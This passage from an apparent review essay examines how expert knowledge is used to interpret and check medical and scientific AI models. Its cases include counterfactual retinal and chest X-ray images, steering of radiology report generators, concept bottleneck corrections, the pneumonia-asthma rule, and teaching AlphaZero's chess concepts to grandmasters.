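| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Enlarged left ventricle | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |

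Lang and colleagues used the known signs as positive controls. An ophthalmologist can diagnose a cataract from spokes in the lens, so a method that failed to find them in a good cataract classifier would be of little use elsewhere. Wider veins are a slightly different control. They are associated with smoking, but nobody uses them to decide who is a smoker, so finding them suggests the method can pick up associations that aren't part of the label's definition.

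The controls don't guarantee that an unfamiliar attribute is equally meaningful. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but their classifiers for blood sugar and smoking reached only about 0.70. An attribute that strongly affects a weak classifier may have little to do with the disease.

#### What each kind of expert contributed

Doctors know that a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, makes the inner eyelids and the whites of the eyes look paler. The haemoglobin classifier responded to less prominent blood vessels there, but it also predicted low haemoglobin more often when the generator made the eyeliner thicker and denser.

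An ophthalmologist described what each attribute showed in the eye images, and a cardiothoracic radiologist did the same for the chest images. The full panel, which also included machine-learning engineers and social scientists, then discussed why each attribute might help the classifier. To explain the eyeliner attribute, the panel drew on the medical fact that low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age and the social fact that women are more likely than men to wear eyeliner. The engineers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner attribute changed that prediction too. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a clue to the patient's sex, and sex as a clue to haemoglobin.

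An ophthalmologist working alone might have reached the same conclusion, since most people know who tends to wear eyeliner. The social scientists' contribution is clearer for the X-ray classifier that predicted race. More conspicuous bones can indicate denser bones, and average bone density differs between racial groups. A radiologist might have accepted this as a biological explanation. The panel declined to call the difference biological because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could also produce it.

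Adding eyeliner to the picture changed the classifier's answer, so something in that edit affects the classifier. This doesn't show that eyeliner affects haemoglobin, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method was not designed to establish causes in patients. To confirm the effect on the classifier, researchers could photograph the same people with and without make-up on the same day. Their haemoglobin would not change, so any consistent change in the prediction would be an error caused by the make-up.

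#### Explanations that fit too easily

The panel discussed attributes together and knew what each classifier was predicting. This helps people combine their knowledge, but it also makes it easier to come up with an explanation for any result. In the results section of their 2023 version, Lang and colleagues report that overexposed X-rays raised the predicted chance of an abnormality, but in the abstract they report that underexposed ones did. The panel attributed the effect to hospitals X-raying their sickest patients in bed with portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure. This explanation fits both directions equally well, so the panel's acceptance of it is little evidence for either.

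Collarbone position posed a similar problem, which a count of the images resolved. Collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside X-rays, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these because they are admitted to hospital more often. Higher collarbones should therefore have raised the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report checking the racial mix of bedside and standing images in the data. The difference matched the classifier's behaviour, not the panel's expectation. The panel was probably right that the type of X-ray mattered, but the direction of its effect had to be checked in the dataset.

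For some attributes, the panel could see the image change but couldn't clearly describe or explain the change. Lang and Cole-Lewis sort the attributes that experts can interpret into four categories: known associations, associations from the clinical literature that need more statistical study, possible discoveries, and likely confounders. The panel's judgment is usually the start of an investigation, because all the categories except the first need further research.

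### Generated retinas

Clinicians can interpret an altered image only if the alteration looks like anatomy. The 2023 studies used generative adversarial networks, but diffusion models have since become better at producing realistic images. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image in many small steps, and a classifier can guide those steps toward a chosen diagnosis.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used this method to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They tested the realism and medical meaning of the altered images separately.

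To test realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three retinal photographs. They were right 36.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. With images from an older method, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* likewise reports that radiologists detected few synthetic X-rays viewed in isolation.

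To test whether the generated photographs showed the intended diagnosis, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or as showing retinopathy that needs referral. They gave the intended answer for 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. The difference was not significant, but the study was small. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.41 to 1.65, so if accuracy on real images is 81%, accuracy on generated ones could plausibly be from about 64% to 88%. Ilanchezian and colleagues had also chosen generated images that more than five participants had previously mistaken for real, so the result applies to the method's more realistic images.

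Specialist knowledge mattered more for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina's layers in cross-section. Ophthalmologists detected the generated scans more often than chance for all four diagnoses, and 66.7% of the time when the scan was supposed to be healthy. The AI researchers did significantly worse. When the generator removed severe disease, it filled the cavities with normal-looking tissue but didn't restore the retina's normal thickness, an error that someone who reads these scans every day is more likely to notice.

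#### A convincing picture of which classifier?

Neither test checked whether the pictures faithfully show what the classifier uses. The diffusion model had learned from thousands of images of retinas, including diseased ones, so it could draw a convincing haemorrhage even if the classifier steered it only vaguely toward "diseased".

An ordinary classifier may change its answer after alterations too small for people to see. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used one to guide the alterations, it often added lesions that were barely noticeable. They got clear lesions from a robust classifier, which they had trained to resist such tiny alterations. But its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one, so they combined guidance from both.

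The combined images are easier for an ophthalmologist to interpret, but they partly reflect the less accurate classifier. If a hospital used the ordinary classifier, that classifier's mistakes might come from patterns that the combined images leave out. The images may still be very useful for teaching students or explaining a disease to patients, because they need to be realistic and medically meaningful for those uses, not faithful to a classifier.

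### Editing models that write radiology reports

More recent work in radiology edits the model's activations instead of the image. These models read a chest X-ray and write the findings section of a report rather than only choosing a diagnosis, so an edit can change one finding correctly and several others by accident.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-writing model, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o name the features from text alone because they doubted that GPT-4o could read X-rays well. They scored each name by how well a language model could use it to predict where the feature was active. Of 16,384 features, only 288 scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which is roughly the score that guessing would give.

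They steered with some of the best-named features on 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model compared each edited report with the unedited one and scored the changes as on-target or off-target. Even for the most selective feature, only 11.3% of reports had on-target changes and no off-target ones. Across all features, steering changed nothing in about 35% of cases. In one report, steering with a feature named for notifying doctors by telephone added a collapsed lung and fluid around the other lung.

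No radiologist scored these edits, and the judge was asked to compare two reports, not to check either against the X-ray. In one example, there was no fluid around the lungs according to the original report. Raising a feature for such fluid made the model report a small amount on the left, and the judge gave the edit full marks for its on-target change. If the original report was right, the edit introduced an error. That is acceptable when testing whether a feature controls a topic, but it isn't evidence that the edits improve reports.

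A radiologist could also judge side effects better. The same edit made the report mention partial collapse of lung tissue, which often accompanies fluid. The judge counted this as off-target, but a radiologist might consider it a natural consequence.

Bouzid and colleagues found that more frequently active features tended to have larger on-target effects, and suggested that the model had learned these features better. Alternatively, any disturbance might change a report's statements about common topics. Since most chest X-ray reports include a sentence about fluid around the lungs, even steering in a random direction would probably change that sentence sometimes. Testing random directions of the same size would show how often this happens.

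#### A better score with more errors

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, tried to make reports from three models more accurate. They chose features by their effects instead of their names. They ablated about 500 candidate features one at a time on 100 validation cases and counted the errors in the resulting reports. They listed a feature for suppression if ablating it reduced errors, and for boosting if ablating it increased them.

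For the main model, RadVLM, the final edit lowered the suppressed features by 20% and raised the boosted ones by 20%. Changes this small were less likely to push features outside their natural range than doubling them or setting them to zero.

Automatic metrics scored the results. The main one, GREEN, uses a language model to compare the generated report with the one a radiologist originally wrote. Its score is

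GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

RadVLM's average score rose from 27.7% to 28.8%, a statistically significant increase, and the other two models improved somewhat more. But RadVLM also made more errors in total.

| Significant errors in 3,314 reports | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
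| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| Errors in comparisons with earlier images | 265 | 202 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The score can rise even when the number of errors rises, because it also increases with the number of matched findings. Suppose the radiologist's report has five findings, and the model matches two and misses three. Its score is 2/5, or 0.40. After an edit, the model matches three, misses two and invents two. It now makes four errors instead of three, but its score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

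Deciding whether that trade is worthwhile takes clinical judgement. Missing a tumour is usually worse than reporting a harmless shadow that isn't there, but false findings can lead to unnecessary scans and treatment. The edit was intended to reduce hallucination, but it added about one false finding for every three reports. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. On a separate collection of X-rays, the same edit reduced total errors by 713, so the increase isn't inevitable.

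This test used radiologists' knowledge only through their original reports. A radiologist might leave out a minor finding that is visible on the X-ray, and GREEN would then count the model's correct mention of it as false. Radiologists could check a sample of the new "false findings" against the images and count how many are really there. They could also rate how much harm each error would do, which a simple count ignores.

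### When a clinician corrects the model

Steering requires researchers to guess what a feature means. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by training a model to predict named concepts, then to base its answer only on them:

image x → concepts c → answer y

For knee X-rays, the model graded the severity of arthritis using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that concept and the model will recalculate the grade. The doctor is changing an internal value, but the developers chose its intended meaning in advance.

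In Koh and colleagues' experiments, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's existing labels, which were assumed to be always right, so the experiments measured how much a perfect clinician could help.

A real clinician may make the concept less accurate. Suppose the model is right about bone spurs with probability m and the clinician with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and the probability that it is the clinician is

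q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + m(1 − q)]

With m = 0.90 and q = 0.85, this is about 0.39. A clinician who overruled the model at every disagreement would be wrong in 61% of those cases, and accuracy on that concept would fall from 90% to 85%. With q = 0.95, the clinician would be right in 68% of disagreements. Clinicians can do better than these figures by overruling the model only when they are sure, provided their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

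Another problem arises when a clinician is uncertain but can only answer yes or no. Suppose the model calculates a grade of 1 + 2c, where c is its probability of a bone spur. At c = 0.3, the grade is 1.6. A clinician who thinks a spur is 60% likely will say yes, which sets c to 1 and raises the grade to 3. Entering 0.6 would have given 2.2.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) studied how models handle corrections from people who are unsure. They asked people to relabel bird photographs and record how sure they were, and also simulated uncertainty with images of handwritten digits. Existing models had trouble with uncertain corrections, and training on uncertain labels helped in some cases. The participants weren't clinicians, so this is only indirect evidence about medicine, but it supports letting doctors enter a probability and training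 the model to expect one.

Another limitation of the original design is that correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even those that usually occur with it. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a correction to one concept update related ones, so fewer corrections are needed. A mistaken correction would presumably affect related concepts too.

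Naming a concept in advance doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right part of the image to predict it. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept predictions back to the image and found that they often didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. A model might predict "bone spur" from the general appearance of an arthritic knee. If a clinician corrected that prediction, the grade would still change as intended, because the final step uses only the concept's value. But the model could make the same mistake on the next patient. To find out why, researchers would have to alter the X-ray itself, for instance by removing the spur and leaving the rest of the knee unchanged.

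## Where expert priors mislead, and how disagreements are settled

A clinician who overrules a model relies on an expert prior, which is what a specialist expects before seeing the result. A prior can be well reasoned and still be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review, repeats two examples. Doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Before these results were known, a panel of specialists would probably have rejected a model that correctly predicted either one.

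Expert judgement can also mislead researchers in less obvious ways. Experts may have no prior, use a scale that leaves something out, answer a different question from the one the model answered, or find an explanation for any result they see.

### Reading sex from a retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks learned to predict the patient's sex, among other things, with an AUC of 0.97 on both 12,026 new patients from a British study and 999 patients from American eye clinics.

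Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked which was the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs scored 52.0%.

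Suppose researchers suppressed a feature in such a network, the prediction changed from male to female, and they asked an ophthalmologist whether the change made sense. The ophthalmologist would be equally likely to say yes whether or not the feature represented a real difference between men's and women's eyes. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the answer would provide no evidence, though polite wording might hide that. The ophthalmologist should instead say that they have no expectation.

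Poplin and colleagues did give ophthalmologists something they could judge, heat maps of the parts of each photograph that mattered most to a prediction. Ophthalmologists who didn't know what the network was predicting recorded which anatomy the maps highlighted in 100 images. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For age, smoking and blood pressure, they often highlighted the blood vessels, a result Poplin and colleagues call encouraging.

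The maps are weaker evidence than they look. They came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the ones that produced the main results, so the maps may not show what the more accurate networks used. They also mark where to look without showing what is different there. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes similar maps as biologically coherent because retinal vessel width is related to blood pressure. But it found that several studies had not checked whether the highlighted regions contained clinically meaningful damage. Vessels are a sensible place to look for almost any circulatory problem, so a map that highlights them will rarely surprise anyone.

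### Knee pain that the X-ray grade missed

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes two explanations. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses.

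Jure Leskovec and colleagues at Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested this by training a network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the grade that a radiologist gave. They then compared how much of the racial gap in pain each measure could account for. If G is the gap between the average pain scores of the two groups, and G′ is the gap that remains between patients with the same severity score, then

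share accounted for = (G − G′) / G

The gap was 9% smaller (95% interval 3% to 16%) between patients with the same radiologists' grade, and 43% smaller between patients to whom the network gave the same score. The second reduction was 4.7 times as large as the first (3.2 to 11.8). The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

If the grade had been the ground truth, this network would have looked poor. A feature that responded to a painful form of damage missing from the grading scale would have lowered the network's agreement with radiologists, so removing the feature would have counted as an improvement. This could happen even if the radiologists applied the scale perfectly.

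Another possible explanation for the 43% is that the network recognises a patient's race from the X-ray, as the chest X-ray classifier studied by Lang and colleagues could, and predicts more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. The network did better when its training data included minority patients than when it trained on equally many patients without them, but this fits both explanations. Only the diverse data could teach the network about damage that is more common in those patients, or that they report more pain.

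Comparing the two knees of one person would be a better test. Race, income and stress are the same for both, so if the network gives the higher score to the more painful knee, it must be responding to something about the knee. The remaining 57% of the gap could still come from causes outside the knee.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned simple rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors, however, consider asthma a serious danger for these patients.

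Both were right, about different things. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The program had estimated

P(death | asthma, usual care)

while the doctors were thinking of

P(death | asthma, no hospital care)

Only the quantity the doctors had in mind is useful for deciding whether to admit a patient. A model that followed the rule would send asthmatics home because intensive care had saved earlier asthmatic patients.

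The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to correct what a network had learned about asthma, but had no way to find similar mistakes that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, which could have led the network to learn that pregnancy was protective.

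The doctors explained the asthma rule after the fact. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they heard about it at a project meeting and, after careful thought, said it was probably a true pattern because asthmatics had probably been admitted at once. Their explanation is still a good one because hospital records could contradict it. It would fail if asthmatics had not reached intensive care more often or sooner than other patients. The most direct test would be to withhold intensive care from some asthmatics at random, which would be unethical.

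#### Does removing the asthma term make the model truer?

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets physicians correct such patterns themselves. It works on generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. A physician can redraw a curve on the screen. Because the terms are added together, changing one doesn't change the others, so the physician knows exactly what the edit did. This is a big advantage over editing a neural network.

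Wang and colleagues, working with a physician, set the asthma term to zero. In the edited model, asthma has no effect on risk, which is unlikely to be true under either reading of the question. The numbers below are invented, except for the average, which is close to the 10.9% death rate in the patient data.

| Estimate for a typical asthmatic | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| True risk with the care asthmatics received | 5% |
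| Original model | 5% |
| Edited model | 11% |
| True risk without hospital care | 25% |

The original model's predictions are correct for the question about usual care. The edited model's predictions are correct for neither question, but they are closer on the one that matters for admission, so the edited model is safer. The slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the original model as good for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare with the care they normally get, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

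To make the model more accurate about admission, someone would have to give asthma a positive value, which can't be estimated from the data because few asthmatics went without care. Wang and colleagues call their edit conservative for this reason and say that further experiments are needed.

Removing the asthma term may also be an incomplete fix. In Caruana and colleagues' model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, possibly because those patients also received early and aggressive care. If so, an asthmatic with chronic lung disease would still have a predicted risk lowered by that care after the asthma term was removed.

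Testing the edited model on the old records doesn't settle whether the edit was right. The original model predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger, and the team raised that prediction to match the one for slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and produced two new false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. But if the oldest patients had survived because doctors took special care of them, a correct edit would also have looked like a mistake on those records.

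#### What physicians want and what they believe

Experts sometimes edit a model mainly to avoid the more harmful kind of error, rather than to make it more accurate. In a model that predicted which children would need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the predicted risk fell at the very lowest blood pressures. Readings that low are probably measurement errors. A physician raised the predicted risk anyway, because a false alarm is better than a missed case. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm, Wang and colleagues say they might lower the predictions instead.

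An expert's approval of an edit can reflect what they want the model to do as well as what they believe. When seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment, five said it made sense that applicants with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay, since they might have little experience with loans. Two of those five still removed the pattern, one because they did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. Another participant worried that people could add "whatever relationship they want" to a model.

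It is better to ask an expert separately whether an edit makes the model's claim more accurate and whether it makes the model better to use. A yes to the second question shouldn't count as evidence that the claim is more accurate.

### An explanation for every bump in the curve

Caruana and colleagues also looked closely at how predicted risk changed with age, and offered an explanation for nearly every detail.

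| Age | Predicted risk | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Jumps slightly | Retirement changes people's activity, health insurance and willingness to seek care |
| 86 | Jumps again | Doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump isn't real |
| Over 85 | Stays high but doesn't keep rising | Treatment still works, other illnesses kill first, or the model missed a rise |
| Over 100 | Falls | The model fitted noise, or people who live this long have protective genes |

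They present these as possibilities and suggest training the model on other patients to see whether the jump at 86 persists. They also list more general causes for such details, including chance and unrecorded facts about the patients. This is a careful response to a surprising curve, but the table also shows how easily a knowledgeable person can explain a rise, a plateau and a fall.

The retirement explanation would also have fitted the opposite result. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65, so if risk had dropped in people's late sixties, better insurance would have been the obvious reason. The panel's explanation of X-ray exposure in the study by Lang and colleagues had the same weakness.

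Researchers can test whether experts find opposite results equally plausible. They could show some physicians the true curve and others a curve with the jump turned into a drop, and ask each group to rate its plausibility. If the ratings are the same, the physicians' approval is not evidence that the curve is right. The same test works for edits to a neural network. An expert who finds it plausible that suppressing a feature raises a risk score should find it less plausible that suppressing it lowers the score.

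An explanation is more useful when it leads to a further prediction. Caruana warns in his slides that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to "human/social/policy effects". If retirement causes a jump, it should appear at a younger age in a country where people retire at 60, whereas a jump caused by ageing should stay at the same age.

### Would scoring by agreement discard discoveries?

If researchers count an edit as successful only when experts agree with the result, a model that has learned something new will look faulty where it is most valuable. This is a serious objection to using experts as ground truth. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* raises a similar concern about medical imaging, where current dogma can keep specialists from proposing the right hypothesis. The knee-pain network is a good example of what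 might be lost by requiring expert agreement.

Chess provides some evidence that strong models depart from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy dropped to 50–65%, which they describe as a drift toward "alien representations". They may be right, but the deeper layers also have to choose a move, and the model may discard information about the centre once it has used it. A poor match with human concepts therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliar ones have replaced them.

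The usual reply to the objection is that most surprising results are errors or artefacts. Two examples are the influence of eyeliner on the haemoglobin classifier and the apparent protective effect of asthma. Neither was a medical discovery, and treating the asthma result as one could have killed people. Nobody seems to have counted how many surprising results hold up, so "most" is a judgement from experience. It is probably right, because a model can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right about something new.

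The objection and the reply are compatible if researchers treat a disagreement as a hypothesis to test, not as a final score. Suppose 5 of every 100 surprising results are real discoveries, and a test passes 80% of real discoveries and 5% of artefacts.

| | Real discoveries | Artefacts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surprises | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Pass one test | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Pass two independent tests | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |

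Accepting every surprise would add 95 false discoveries to the five real ones, while rejecting them all would lose those five. One test isn't enough here, even a fairly good one, but requiring surprises to pass two tests keeps about three of the five discoveries and almost no artefacts.

The 5% starting figure should depend on how the model compares with experts on something researchers can check. Researchers have some reason to trust a strange move by a chess program that beats every grandmaster, but much less reason to trust a strange result from the blood-sugar classifier, which has an AUC of 0.70.

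### Settling a disagreement

Several kinds of test can show whether the model or the expert is right. Researchers can look for a confounder, a third factor that would produce the pattern even if the claim were false, such as the care that asthmatics received. They can check whether the pattern holds in new data, or change one thing in the real system and measure what happens, as the drug trials did. They can also teach the pattern to experts and see whether the experts get better at the task. Four cases show how much these tests can settle.

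#### Fourteen guesses about men's and women's eyes

Delavari and colleagues looked for features of the retina that networks detect but ophthalmologists don't. They trained a network to predict sex, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new images. It was much less accurate than the network Poplin and colleagues had built. They examined heat maps and photographs altered to make the network's prediction more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

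From these pictures they wrote 14 hypotheses, each predicting that a particular measurement would be higher in men or in women. They tested all 14 by measuring 100 photographs the network had not seen, and nine held up. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up after a correction for the number of tests. The table shows the effect sizes (the difference between men's and women's averages, divided by how much individuals vary) for seven of the nine.

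| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions and ends of vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
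| Area covered by vessels, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

The test could have refuted every hypothesis, and it refuted or failed to support nine of the 14. It also shows why a single round isn't enough. The area covered by vessels in the whole photograph seemed to differ clearly in the small sample, but the difference vanished in the larger one. All the confirmed effects shrank too, as one would expect when researchers keep the results that looked best the first time.

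The five results that passed amount to fewer than five separate findings. Vessels with more branches also tend to have more junctions and greater total length, so three of the five results measure much the same thing. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are fair here because Delavari and colleagues stated the directions beforehand, but only three of the five results would have passed two-sided tests.

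They then taught the differences to the 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes, using a short presentation and 50 practice pairs. Afterwards the ophthalmologists chose the man's eye 65.9% of the time, up from 51.6%. If the differences had been too small to see, or had existed only in the measurements, the score should have stayed near 50%.

The people with no medical training improved just as much, to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with telling the sex of day-old chicks, which was thought to take years to learn until researchers described the key feature to beginners, who soon did as well as professionals. The practice pairs came with the correct answers, though, so some of the learning may have come from the answers rather than the five differences. A group that practised without the presentation would show how much the descriptions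 added.

When the task is to choose between one man's eye and one woman's, the percentage of correct answers can be compared directly with an AUC. The ophthalmologists' 0.66 is close to the small network's results and far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported, so most of what the better network uses is still unknown. The tests also measured eyes and people rather than the network, so they don't show whether the network uses the darker area around the optic disc. To find out, researchers would have to lighten that area in photographs of men and see whether the prediction changes.

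#### Labels missing from a protein database

Some of the apparent false matches in *InterPLM* pointed to gaps in Swiss-Prot, the protein database. Suppose a feature in a protein model is active at 20 places, and Swiss-Prot labels 18 of them as binding sites. The feature's measured precision is 90%, because the other two count as false positives. If those two are binding sites that the curators overlooked, its true precision is 100%.

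Such a disagreement is easier to settle than most because it concerns a specific place in a specific protein. A biologist can check whether the amino acids that do the binding in the 18 labelled sites are also present in the other two. If they are missing, the feature probably responds to something that merely resembles a binding site. A biologist could also check a second database, but some databases assign labels by comparing a protein's sequence with those of known proteins. The model also learned from sequences, so both could be wrong about the same sequence if it only resembles a binding site.

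An experiment on the real protein avoids this problem, and its result could override both the model and the curators. If biologists change the key amino acid and the protein binds as well as before, the proposed label is wrong.

#### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model that uses these pieces to detect brain diseases. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, describes it as analysing DNA methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. So one would expect its predictions to depend mainly on those marks.

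Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, examined how the Pleiades model detects Alzheimer's disease and reports that the model relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments. To test this, Goodfire trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Goodfire also reports that this classifier worked on an independent group of patients.

If the simple model's AUC had been near 0.5, it would have refuted the idea that fragment lengths contain enough information to help detect the disease. Testing the pattern on the second group of patients could have shown that it was specific to the first. A readable classifier that passes both tests is much better evidence than a list of features with sensible names.

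A confounder could still pass both. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers, and did so in both groups, the DNA lengths would differ for reasons unrelated to the brain. Researchers could split samples from the same people, process the parts after different delays, and measure how much the classifier's scores change.

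The simple model also doesn't prove that Pleiades relies on fragment length, since length could be informative without Pleiades using it. A direct test would change the lengths in the input, leave the methylation marks alone, and measure the change in Pleiades's prediction. Goodfire calls the work a pilot study in its technical report, which fits the evidence better than the description on its website, "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model.

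#### Teaching grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts that people might not know, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess article, they looked for positions where AlphaZero and an only slightly weaker earlier version chose different moves, since AlphaZero had probably learned the concepts behind its moves late.

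They kept only directions that were both novel and teachable. A direction was novel if it fitted the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games. It was teachable if a weaker network that studied examples of the concept got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new examples. Teachability is a useful test in itself, because a direction that represented nothing general would not help the weaker network with positions it hadn't seen.

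Four grandmasters then took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Each saw 36 to 48 positions. They chose moves in a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then chose moves in new positions with the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

If the concepts had been meaningless or impossible for people to grasp, the grandmasters should not have improved consistently. But there were only four of them, and if each had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have done better one time in 16. Schut and colleagues also marked the answers against AlphaZero's moves, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero. That is probably close to playing better chess, since AlphaZero is so strong, and evaluating the grandmasters' moves with a different chess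 program could test this.

The Lichess article also suggests that the grandmasters' early mistakes may reflect weaker calculation rather than a missing concept. In one position, AlphaZero moves its bishop to attack a knight, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's position later. The natural alternative is to put the bishop on a quieter square at once. A grandmaster may know the idea behind AlphaZero's move and still reject it after missing one reply several moves ahead.

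Asking the players to explain their choices would help separate the two. If a grandmaster mentions the weakening pawn move before seeing AlphaZero's solution, the concept wasn't new to that player. A second group could study the same number of AlphaZero's solutions from positions that don't involve the concept. If that group improved equally, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style and nothing specific to the direction that Schut and colleagues found.
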